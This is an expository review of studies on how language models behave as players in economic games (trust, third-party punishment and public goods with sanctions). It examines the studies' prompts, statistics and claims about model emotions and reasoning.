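A sender who never sends anything ends with $100. The most a sender can end with is $150 against a receiver who returns half and $300 against one who returns everything, so never sending scores 67 and 33 per cent of the maximum. When told to maximise profit, o1-mini got exactly these scores. Li and colleagues describe the results of o1-mini and o3-mini, OpenAI reasoning models newer than GPT-4o-mini, as a collapse of trust.

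In one transcript, o1-mini treats the ten-round game as a single round and reasons that a profit-seeking receiver would keep everything. The same argument holds over ten rounds if both players are selfish and know when the game ends. The receiver would keep everything in the last round, so it would have no reason to build trust in the round before, and so on back to the first. But this receiver wasn't selfish, which a sender can't discover without sending something.

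DeepSeek-R1 at first reached the same conclusion, then considered sending a small amount as a test. Testing left it with about $93 against a receiver who returned nothing, and with about $135 and $225 against the other two receivers. A sender who never sent anything would have ended with $100.

Much of the collapse is due to the wording of the objective. When told to be helpful, o3-mini earned nearly the maximum from both receivers who returned money, and still kept 92 per cent of its money against the one who returned nothing. When told to seek risk, it sent that receiver everything and ended with nothing. The profit instruction seems to have led o3-mini to follow the textbook solution for selfish players, even though it could adapt to its partner.

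### What models give back

A receiver has to return at least a third of the tripled money for the sender to break even. People return 37 per cent on average, or about $1.12 for every dollar sent, according to a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, collected 50 answers from each of five leading models of mid-2024. An investor (the sender) gave a banker (the receiver) $50, which grew to $150. As the banker, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100, the investment plus half the profit. All the models' answers in the study's games clustered much more tightly than people's did.

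Returning $100 is more than equality requires. The investor kept $50 of the original $100 and so ends with $150, while the banker ends with $50. Returning $50 would have left each with $100. Inequity aversion can't explain the extra $50. While the banker is ahead, each dollar returned costs the banker a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so returning money is worthwhile if β, the weight on being ahead, exceeds one half. Once the two are level, returning more would both reduce the banker's payoff and put the banker behind.

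Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, estimate that chatbots act as if they maximise an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. If both payoffs count equally, an investor should send everything, since each dollar sent becomes three, but the partner could return any amount, because returning money leaves the total unchanged. Yet Xie, Liu and colleagues found that most of the models invested about half, whereas many people invested everything.

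Calling the receiver a "banker" may affect how much a model returns. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) prints a receiver prompt of this kind, in which the banker settles an investment and keeps the rest as profit. Returning an investment and sharing the profit is ordinary in business, so a model could have learned to do it from text about finance, without anything like gratitude. The same prompt also gives each player the goal of earning more, and a banker who took that literally in a single round would return nothing.

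### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure the return that a model expects before it sees any evidence. They showed the model five past exchanges, in which the senders had invested $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and asked what share a new receiver would return. They then generated five new exchanges in which the receiver returned each dollar received with a probability equal to the model's answer. They showed the model these exchanges and asked again, running the cycle 30 times. They ran 270 such chains for each model, with starting shares from 10 to 90 per cent.

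The method works because five exchanges are too little evidence to override the model's own assumption. Suppose that the assumption is equivalent to having already seen *a* dollars returned and *b* dollars kept. The five receivers get $75 in total, so if they return Y dollars, the model's next answer is

r = (a + Y) / (a + b + 75)

On average, each cycle moves the answer closer to a/(a + b), multiplying the remaining distance by 75/(a + b + 75). The spread of human return rates in the meta-analysis corresponds to an a + b of about 17, which makes this factor about 0.82. After 20 cycles, less than 2 per cent of the original distance remains. The chains in the experiment also typically settled within about 20 cycles.

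Of the 20 models tested, GPT-4.1's estimates came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower returns than people do. The distributions for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, had two separate peaks, so a single average would describe them badly.

These numbers are the model's predictions of what another player would do, not its own returns. The prompt told it to imagine that it was a behavioural economist. To check how the predictions relate to its behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after seeing one past exchange. Its returns correlated at 0.82 with those predicted from its elicited assumption, but the correlation was still 0.79 when the researchers instead assumed that every return rate was equally likely beforehand. Most of the fit therefore came from the exchange that GPT-4.1 had just seen, which suggests that it largely follows what the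 previous receiver did.

### Generosity, equal splitting and reciprocity

A high return rate could come from at least three rules. A generous receiver returns the same share however much arrives. A receiver who wants an equal split returns whatever makes the final totals equal. A reciprocal receiver returns a larger share to a sender who risked more, as one would expect from gratitude. If the sender starts with $100 and the receiver with nothing, all three rules could lead to the same return when the sender passes $50.

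| Amount sent | Receiver holds | Generosity (always a third) | Equal split | Reciprocity (share rises with amount sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $75 | $25 | $0 | $12.50 |
| $50 | $150 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $75 | $225 | $75 | $100 | $112.50 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $150 | $200 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned $100, which rules out an equal split of the final totals, since that would mean returning $50. But a receiver who always returns two-thirds would also return $100, and so would one who was grateful for a large investment. An experiment that tests only a $50 investment can't tell these rules apart.

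The equal-split rule also depends on how much the receiver starts with. If both players start with $100, equal totals require the receiver to return twice the amount sent, which is always two-thirds of the tripled money, so equal splitting looks the same as constant generosity. In this common version of the game, the receiver would return $100 for a $50 investment, and the two models may have carried over that answer.

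Yan and colleagues can't use the amount sent to tell the rules apart, because their method assumes that the share returned is the same whatever the amount, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They found, however, that the share varies with the sender's character. For a sender described as neither warm nor competent, GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 18 per cent. Competence alone raised this to 20 per cent, warmth alone to about 35 per cent, and both together to about 45 per cent. Neither constant generosity nor equal splitting predicts this, since the payoffs don't change. The larger predicted returns go to kind people, though, rather than to people who have just taken a risk, and a model could have learned from text that people treat kind strangers better.

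High returns aren't clear evidence of gratitude in people either. *The Dynamics of Trust* (2026) summarises a 2006 study in three countries, which found that unconditional kindness was the main influence on what receivers returned. The label "guilt" can also mislead. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses it for how much a player dislikes being ahead, a weight in the inequity-aversion formula. A receiver with a high value always tries to return the fair split, whatever the sender expected, so "guilt" here means a preference for equal splits rather than guilt aversion.

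Experimenters can already test the rules on people. In *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, receivers stated in advance how much they would return for each of six possible transfers, from €0.50 to €3. The researchers averaged the six answers, which hides how returns change with the transfer. A model could answer the same six questions in separate runs, and the experimenter could vary the receiver's starting money to identify equal splitting. Another condition could test for gratitude by setting the transfer with a random draw, so that the receiver has no trusting sender to repay.

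## Do language models pay to punish unfairness in one-off encounters?

A responder who rejects a low offer may be taking revenge. The third-party punishment game removes that motive because the player who can pay to punish is only an observer.

### Thirty points, two strangers and an observer

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran this game with 4,068 simulated observers and 1,159 people. Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, who has to accept the division. The split is either equal (15:15) or favours Player 1 (16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10). The observer holds 10 points and may pay a stated price, from 0 to 9 points, to wipe out everything Player 1 has earned. Player 2 keeps the same share whatever the observer does, so no one gains points from punishment. There are 60 rounds, one for each combination of split and price, and each round has two new players. The people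 played for real money, but a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, so punishing cost them at most 0.09 yuan per round.

The observers were played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, and the other two are standard chat models. Each model played 1,017 characters, one based on each person in the main study. The prompt listed that person's age, sex and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity, followed by an instruction to forget being an AI.

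The 4,068 observers are therefore four models each playing 1,017 characters, and punishment varied less among these characters than among real people. The share of rounds in which an individual punished had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points among the people, 11 among R1's characters and only 3 among V3's.

In every round, observers also rated how they felt when they saw the split and how they felt after their decision. Each rating consisted of two numbers from −100 to 100, one for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and one for arousal (how intense it was).

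### A penalty for almost any unequal split

People punished Player 1 in 35 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for o3-mini, 79 for R1, 82 for V3 and 86 for GPT-3.5. Fifty of the 60 rounds have an unequal split, so an observer who punished only unequal splits, and every one of them, would punish in 83 per cent of rounds. When the researchers removed the characters from the prompt, V3 and R1 both punished in 83 per cent of rounds.

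The regression has a separate estimate for every combination of split and price, so the rates for individual rounds can be calculated from its coefficients. The table shows five of these combinations.

| Observer | 15:15, free to punish | 16:14, free | 16:14, price 6 | 20:10, free | 20:10, price 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 10% | 84% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 48% | 100% | 87% |
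| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 85% | 99% | 98% |

When a single point moved from Player 2 to Player 1, o3-mini and the two DeepSeek models went from rarely or never punishing to punishing almost every time. People reacted much less strongly to the same change, and their punishment kept rising as the split got worse.

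Liu and colleagues also report that the models responded less to the cost of punishing than people did. The table supports this for V3, which punished a 20:10 split every time, even when doing so cost 6 of its 10 points. The claim fits o3-mini less well. Its rate of punishing a 16:14 split halved when the cost rose from zero to 6 points, though at 6 points it still punished nearly five times as often as people did.

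GPT-3.5 punished slight unfairness more often when punishing cost more. An observer who punishes an equal split isn't enforcing fairness, yet GPT-3.5 did this in 42 per cent of rounds when it was free and 83 per cent when it cost 4 points. GPT-3.5 had refused over 90 per cent of the researchers' prompts, so for this model they added a message describing the task as hypothetical and without real consequences. That may be one reason why the cost didn't deter it.

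The wording of the instructions probably explains part of the jump between 15:15 and 16:14. The instructions describe an allocation of exactly 15 to Player 2 as possibly fair and then add that "other allocations are not absolutely fair." This gave the models the boundary between fair and unfair in advance, and three of the four punished allocations on the unfair side. People had similar instructions, yet most of them did not punish a 16:14 split even when punishing was free.

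Inequity aversion can't explain the models' pattern of paying. Suppose the split is 16:14 and the price is 6. An observer who accepts has 10 points and is behind the two players by 6 and 4. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages these gaps over the two players, so accepting is worth 10 − 5α, where α measures dislike of being behind. An observer who pays has 4 points, is behind Player 2 by 10 and is ahead of Player 1 by 4, which is worth 4 − 5α − 2β, where β measures dislike of being ahead. Paying is therefore worse by 6 + 2β, however much the observer dislikes being behind. People paid in 10 per cent of these rounds, but V3 paid in 94 per cent, R1 in 86 and GPT-3.5 in 85.

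The models seem instead to have followed something close to a rule that unequal splits deserve punishment. Liu and colleagues take a similar view, and compare the pattern to models' known tendency to settle on one "correct" answer and adjust it little to the circumstances.

Not all models given the same definition of fairness behave this way. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran almost the same game with five models and 54 people. V3 again punished unequal splits at a high rate and largely ignored the price. The smallest Llama 3 model punished often but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness. Qwen 2.5, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely punished, although its instructions contained the same sentence about unfair allocations.

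The results for GPT-3.5 also differ between the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average and mostly left equal splits alone. In the larger experiment, GPT-3.5 punished more than twice as often as people, including for equal splits. The experiments had nearly identical rules and some of the same researchers, but the text around the rules differed, including the descriptions of the characters and the extra message about a hypothetical task. If GPT-3.5's punishment rate depends this much on the surrounding text, neither result shows a stable attitude to unfairness.

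### What the reported feelings can explain

The models reported much stronger feelings than people did. People rated the valence of an unequal split at about −4 on average, close to neutral, while the models' averages ranged from −22 for V3 to −52 for R1. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with their decisions. These are the correlations between valence and punishment among unequal splits, with the price held constant:

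| Observer | Correlation of valence with punishment |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 |
| People | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 |

A negative correlation means that observers who felt worse punished more. The ratings account for about half of the variation in punishment for o3-mini and less than 4 per cent for people, based on the squared correlations. Punishing was also associated with feeling better afterwards. In the rounds where they punished, R1's valence rose from −51 to 17 and o3-mini's from −31 to 11. GPT-3.5 was again the exception and reported feeling worse after punishing.

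This looks like anger that rises at unfairness and eases once the culprit is punished. But people rated their reaction to the split before they learned the price, whereas the models received the split and the price together and wrote both ratings and the decision in a single line. A model's first rating could therefore already reflect the price.

The difference matters even more for the reasoning models, because they write out their chain of thought before that line. o3-mini may have decided to punish while reasoning and then chosen a feeling rating to match. In that case the rating can't have caused the decision, even if it appears earlier in the line.

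The sample answer in the prompt may also have steered the ratings. It showed a valence of −33 before the decision, a choice to punish, and a valence of 24 afterwards, and three of the models reported the same pattern of feeling bad, punishing and feeling better. But the sample can't fully explain the ratings, because the sample answer in Zhou and colleagues' prompt paired punishment with a slightly positive feeling beforehand, and their models still reported worse feelings when they punished.

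Liu and colleagues estimated how much of the split's effect on punishment was mediated by emotion ratings, and how this changed as punishing became more expensive. The mediated part shrank for people but grew for o3-mini and R1. The researchers interpret this growth as emotion overriding cost when the two conflict.

The punishment rates suggest that the emotional part may have grown with the price simply because o3-mini stopped giving the same answer every time. When punishing was free, it punished practically every unequal split, so there was almost no variation for its emotion ratings to explain. At a price of 6, it punished some mild cases and let others go, so there were differences that the ratings could predict.

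The claim that models put emotion before cost rests on another calculation. The researchers trained a program to predict each observer's decision from the split, the price, valence and arousal, then measured how much each contributed to the predictions. For people, the split contributed 34 per cent and the price 31 per cent, with valence and arousal sharing the rest. For o3-mini, valence contributed 43 per cent, arousal 22, the price 27 and the split 9.

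But o3-mini's ratings depend heavily on the split, so the program could infer the split from the ratings and attribute its influence to them. When o3-mini played without an assigned character, the price contributed 44 per cent, slightly more than valence and arousal together. The claim therefore holds for o3-mini only when the prompt describes how emotional and how sensitive to injustice it is supposed to be. For V3 and R1, emotion outweighed the price with or without a character.

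R1's written reasoning contained more words associated with anger and disgust when R1 punished than when it accepted, and the angry words became more frequent in rounds that followed a punishment. People showed no such escalation. However, the prompt had asked R1 for its feelings, so we would expect it to reason about them. As with Ferraz and colleagues' responders, the wording may have little to do with the decision.

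### Does asking about a feeling create one?

To get beyond correlations, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for ratings of feelings, so the models gave only their decision. The models punished less without the ratings, and so did a group of 76 people. By the published coefficients, asking for a rating roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and for o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 for R1, about 11 for V3 and well over 100 for GPT-3.5.

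The researchers call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides the decisions of language models, and argue that it rules out a mere association inherited from the training text. The experiment shows that the request for a rating increases punishment, because the researchers varied that request. It does not establish whether an emotion causes the increase.

Any extra task before the decision might have had the same effect. To test this, the researchers had 66 people solve simple sums, such as X = 10 + 40 and Y = 15 + 35, and click on the answer in the same kind of grid that the others used to rate their feelings. Solving sums did not change how much these people punished, and they punished less than the people who had rated their emotions. The reported test of that difference (p = 0.0004) overstates the certainty because it treats the 142 people's 1,420 decisions as independent, although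 each person made ten. It is sounder to compare the 76 people who rated their emotions with their own earlier decisions, and that comparison shows a modest effect (p = 0.013).

A diagram of the method also includes a version of the arithmetic task for the models, but Liu and colleagues report participants and results for people only, so the control is missing for the models, which show the larger effects. The models' comparison is between a decision alone and a line of five numbers that starts with a feeling, under an instruction to answer from "true feelings". Any of these differences could contribute to the effects.

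A written feeling can also change a decision without any emotion behind it. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Once V3 has written a valence of −40, a decision to punish is the natural continuation, because people who describe themselves as outraged usually act on it.

This explanation is a form of imitation, so the experiment can't rule out imitation as a source of the link between emotion and punishment. A model that had only learned how angry people behave in stories and news reports should respond to its own angry words in this way.

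The sizes of the effects fit this account fairly well. They were largest in GPT-3.5 and V3, which write nothing before the ratings, and smaller in the two models that reason first. One result from GPT-3.5 fits less well. Asking for a rating changed its behaviour more than any other model's, but the rating it gave hardly predicted what it did (the correlation of −0.10 above), so it can't have been following its ratings closely. Perhaps the question alone suggested to the model that the scene called for outrage, whatever rating it gave.

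Experimenters could easily separate these explanations. They could ask for the rating only after the decision, which would keep the emotional question but mean that the model hadn't written down a feeling before deciding. They could also ask the model to rate something irrelevant on the same scale, or insert a rating of their own. If a model punished more after an invented −80 than after an invented −10, the written number would be affecting its decision.

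Evidence from people complicates the comparison. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, let some responders in an ultimatum game write a message to the proposer with their decision. They rejected unfair offers less often than responders who couldn't. People seem to reject offers partly to tell the proposer off, so they have less need to give up money when they can do that for free. Liu and colleagues cite this result to support the claim that expressing an emotion strengthens its influence on people's choices, but it suggests the opposite for rejections.

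The two findings needn't contradict each other. Xiao and Houser's responders addressed the person who had treated them unfairly, whereas nobody in the third-party game learns how the observer feels. Philippsen and colleagues (2023) report that communicating emotions reduced punishment in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players are each tempted to cheat the other, but expressing them privately did not. A private rating can't replace punishment because it gives the observer no chance to complain to Player 1. It may also make people dwell on the unfairness, as Pillutla and Murnighan's questions about feelings may have done.

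The difference suggests a test that none of these experiments ran on a model. The model, as observer, would write a message to Player 1 before deciding whether to pay to punish. If it has a state that works like anger and that complaining relieves, it should punish less afterwards, as people do. If it is only continuing its own text, an angry message should make it punish more. Less punishment wouldn't be conclusive, because a model could also have learned from text that people calm down after speaking their mind, but more punishment would be hard to reconcile with human-like anger.

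### Reasoning models that keep their money and still punish

Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with an experiment in which reasoning made models more selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models, each with a standard chat model and a reasoning model from the same company. They ran every game 100 times per model, using short prompts with no character, definition of fairness or question about feelings.

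In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them all into a pool that doubles, so contributing costs a player 50 points whatever the others do. They also ran two punishment games, in which the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from an offender. In the first, the model is the victim. It and its partner could each give the other 50 points, which would double on arrival, and the model gave but its partner didn't. In the second, the model is an observer and sees Participant B gain 30 points by taking from Participant C, who loses 50.

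| Model | Contributes to the pool | Punishes as the victim | Punishes as an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% |

Reasoning reduced contributions in all four pairs, though only slightly for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed 99 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 93 per cent with it. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less both as victims and as observers, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less as victims but more as observers.

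The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When it had to write out 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut them by 58 per cent. This is better evidence that reasoning changes the choice than a comparison between models, although one chain they describe included the step "ensure self-interest", which pushes the model towards contributing less. They applied these techniques only to the public goods game, so there is no equally direct evidence for punishment.

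Li and Shirado take their title from a human study by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who found that people who decided faster contributed more and concluded that people give by intuition and turn selfish on reflection. That interpretation is still disputed, so the parallel doesn't establish much. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback makes a model's immediate answer generous. They attribute the selfishness partly to reasoning techniques having originated in games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is more of a guess.

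The heavy punishment in *Outraged AI* is compatible with these results. The reasoning models there also punished somewhat less often, in 68 and 79 per cent of rounds compared with 82 and 86 for the chat models. They look severe because *Outraged AI* compares them with people, who punished in 35 per cent of rounds, whereas Li and Shirado had no human participants. Reasoning seems to reduce a very high rate of punishment, but the rate stays well above the human level.

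The prompts also encourage different responses. One asks a character described as sensitive to injustice how it feels about a division already defined as not quite fair. The other leaves the model to decide what matters, and o1, for example, often concluded that punishing wasn't worth it. We can't tell how much each part of the wording contributes without an experiment that varies one part at a time.

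Even so, o1 paid to punish a stranger's offence in 59 per cent of runs, which a player who cared only about its own payoff would never do. More strikingly, R1 always punished as an observer but never contributed to the pool. These choices could be consistent, because contributing costs 50 points and punishing costs 6, and a player with a mild dislike of wrongdoing might well pay the smaller sum and refuse the larger. o3-mini's response to the price in the 16:14 rounds also fits this explanation. The models might be weighing their own payoff against some value they place on punishing offenders.

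An observer could also punish for strategic reasons, to deter the offender or to look fair. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by making the game anonymous and replacing both players in every round. Li and Shirado's prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain", so a model could spend 6 points to get better treatment later. Neither experiment compared punishment that others would hear about with secret punishment. With a model, this comparison would need only one more sentence in the prompt. If models punished less in secret, a concern for appearances, or a copy of the human concern, would explain the punishment better than anger.

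GPT-4o's choices are hard to explain by either anger or inequity aversion, because it punished almost every time on a stranger's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. As the victim, it has 50 points and its partner has 200, and paying to punish changes these to 44 and 170. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this is worthwhile if α is above 0.25. As an observer, it has 100 points, the taker has 130 and the taker's victim has 50, and paying to punish changes these to 94, 100 and 50. This is worthwhile if 12α + 3β is above 6, which requires α to be above 0.4 because β is never larger than α in their model. Anyone who dislikes inequality enough to punish as an observer should therefore punish as a victim too.

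GPT-4o's lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game averaged 10 per cent, which implies an α of only 0.125. That is consistent with its leniency as a victim but far too low to explain its severity as an observer. o1 shows the same contrast, punishing in 4 per cent of runs as the victim and 59 per cent as an observer.

If anger drove the punishment, it would probably be at least as strong over the model's own losses. Training an assistant to stand up for others and ask little for itself would produce the pattern that GPT-4o and o1 show. But the Gemini and DeepSeek models are assistants too, and they punished readily in both roles, so this explanation can at most describe how one company trained its models.

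## Do language models punish free riders and defectors in repeated play?

In a one-off game, an observer who punishes a stranger gains nothing from it later. When the same players meet for ten or fifteen rounds, punishment can change how the others behave, so even a selfish player may have reason to pay for it. Repeated play also shows how a player's reactions change over time. In people, anger rises with provocation and fades with time, so a player acting on anger should respond more harshly to a worse offence and relent once the offender has behaved well for a while. A player who follows a fixed rule or calculates payoffs need not do either.

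Groups of people often rely on punishment to sustain contributions to a public good. Without it, they typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less over time. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed, and this sustained contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compares models with people in later experiments of this kind and reports that people contributed an average of 3 of 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and about 15 with it.

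People will also choose to join groups that allow punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players pick a group with sanctions or one without. Many avoided sanctions at first, but by the final rounds about 93 per cent had joined the group with sanctions.

### What one round pays

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted this design for models, with seven copies of one model playing 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens, joins one of the two groups and decides how much to contribute. Each group's contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its own members. Every player then receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's earnings,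 and each token spent on punishment removes 3.

Suppose that all seven join the sanctioning group and nobody spends anything on sanctions.

- If everyone contributes 20, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and pays each player 32. With the 20 unspent tokens, each ends with 52.
- If nobody contributes, each keeps 20 + 20 = 40.
- If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and pays each player 27.4. The free rider ends with 67.4 and the others with 47.4.

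Each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its owner, so a player who withholds all 20 gains 15.4. If each of the six contributors spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18, which would make free riding unprofitable. But each contributor would prefer that the others pay, so punishment is itself a public good.

Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile, but they cost more than punishment. A contributor would have to receive at least 15.4 more reward tokens than a free rider in every round, whereas punishment costs nothing once everybody contributes.

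The prompts gave the players no goal. They showed each player its own last five rounds, including its stated reasons and any punishment it had received, along with an anonymous record of everyone's choices. The researchers shuffled the players' labels every round and allowed no messages. A player could therefore punish another for its contribution in the current round but could not carry a grudge against that player into the next.

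### Groups that reward instead of punishing

The table compares the models with the people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. The last column gives the share of all players' decisions that were free riding, defined here as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
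| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

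The first four models are standard chat models and the rest are reasoning models. Llama matched people in how much it contributed and in its preference for the sanctioning group. However, people punished more than they rewarded, while Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o punished very little compared with how much they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models enforce cooperation by a different mechanism than people do.

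The comparison is not quite fair, because the human ratio appears to cover all rounds, including early ones with more free riders. No chat model's players contributed as little as 5 tokens, so they had less free riding to punish. Still, nearly half of GPT-4o's contributions were below 15 tokens, and it punished none of them.

The ratio also doesn't show how many tokens players spent, but their earnings allow a rough estimate. A reward token only moves from one player to another, while a punishment token removes four from the game, one from the punisher and three from the target. At Llama's average contribution, each player should have earned 51.2 tokens a round, but they ended with 46.8. The 4.4-token gap implies about one punishment token per player per round and, at Llama's ratio, around 18 reward tokens, nearly the whole allowance of 20.

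Those rewards would have made contributing profitable if they went mainly to contributors. Llama explained one contribution as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That reasoning would be wrong without rewards or any effect on the other players, since a contributed token returns only 0.23, but it could be correct in a group that gives rewards this freely.

o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished the most by the same estimate, with about 2.6 tokens per player per round. Its players earned 37 tokens on average, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. That figure comes from one run, as does o1-preview's, because those models were expensive. The others had five runs each.

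The reasoning models failed in different ways. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero as its players abandoned the sanctioning group. o3-mini at low and medium settings contributed roughly 10 tokens whatever the others did, and o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting. This fits Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning reduces contributions in one-off games.

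o1-mini's behaviour is hard to reconcile with anger. Its groups contained the most free riding, and its players mostly left the group in which they could have punished it. One of them reasoned that a group without sanctions had no means of enforcing cooperation, so contributing nothing was best. Over a quarter of o1-mini's explanations for choosing a group mentioned avoiding complexity, which almost never appeared in the chat models' explanations.

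Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all these explanations into 15 types. One type covers decisions driven by emotions such as frustration or distrust, but the published breakdown does not include it. The chat models appealed to morality in 35 per cent of their explanations for sanctions and 1 per cent of those for contributions.

The researchers also changed the rules for Llama and o1-mini, running each change once. When a punishment token removed only 1 token instead of 3, Llama still contributed 18.8, so it was probably not contributing out of fear of punishment. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 reduces what a player loses by contributing, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4. Rewriting the rules as a story about a community project cut o1-mini's free riding from 69 to 46 per cent and left Llama's behaviour unchanged.

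### Punishment that fails to raise contributions

Teo tested whether the option to punish makes models contribute more, as it does people. The study is a single-author working draft and uses one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model play together for ten rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens per round, and every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the version with punishment, a player can then assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target.

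The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last two columns show whom the players punished and whether they retaliated. A positive targeting slope means players who contributed more received more punishment. The retaliation figure is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Model size (parameters) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Targeting slope | Retaliation correlation |
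|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The option to punish lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens at every model size, whereas it raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the models punished generous players more than stingy ones, the opposite of what anger at free riding would produce. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors.

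People sometimes punish generous players too, and one explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on players who punished them earlier. Teo finds no sign of revenge in the models, since the correlations are all close to zero. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models also targeted high contributors in round 1, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The 7-billion-parameter model did not, as shown by its negative slope in that round.

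The lack of revenge may be due to the set-up, though. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier punishments, and a language model remembers nothing between prompts unless the researcher includes it. If later rounds used the same text, players could not have known they had been punished when they decided whom to punish. The printed history for the contribution decision also gives each player's earnings without listing punishments, so a free rider might have seen a lower total without knowing why. People in the original experiments knew they had been punished and could learn from it.

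Teo cautions that the targeting slopes changed direction between model sizes and moved substantially with the wording. Teo also warns about the program that extracted numbers from the models' text, which recorded no punishment when it failed. The recorded amounts are therefore lower bounds. Teo argues that this has little effect on the slopes and correlations because they are relative measures, but false zeros scattered through the data would normally push a correlation towards zero.

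Teo also changed only the sanction's name, to "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment", and kept its cost and effect the same. The name affected contributions. The 14-billion model's players contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points". The 7-billion model's players contributed 16.0 with "fees" and 12.6 with "punishment". These gaps are larger than the effect of adding the sanction.

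The names did not rank in a consistent order, however. "Punishment", the most loaded word, produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes tested and the lowest at the other. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not its name, depresses contributions. But the cost was the same under all four names, so this comparison can't show that cost matters. Teo gives no margins of error, so some of the differences may also be noise. The published figures cover only contributions, so they don't show whether a loaded word makes models punish more.

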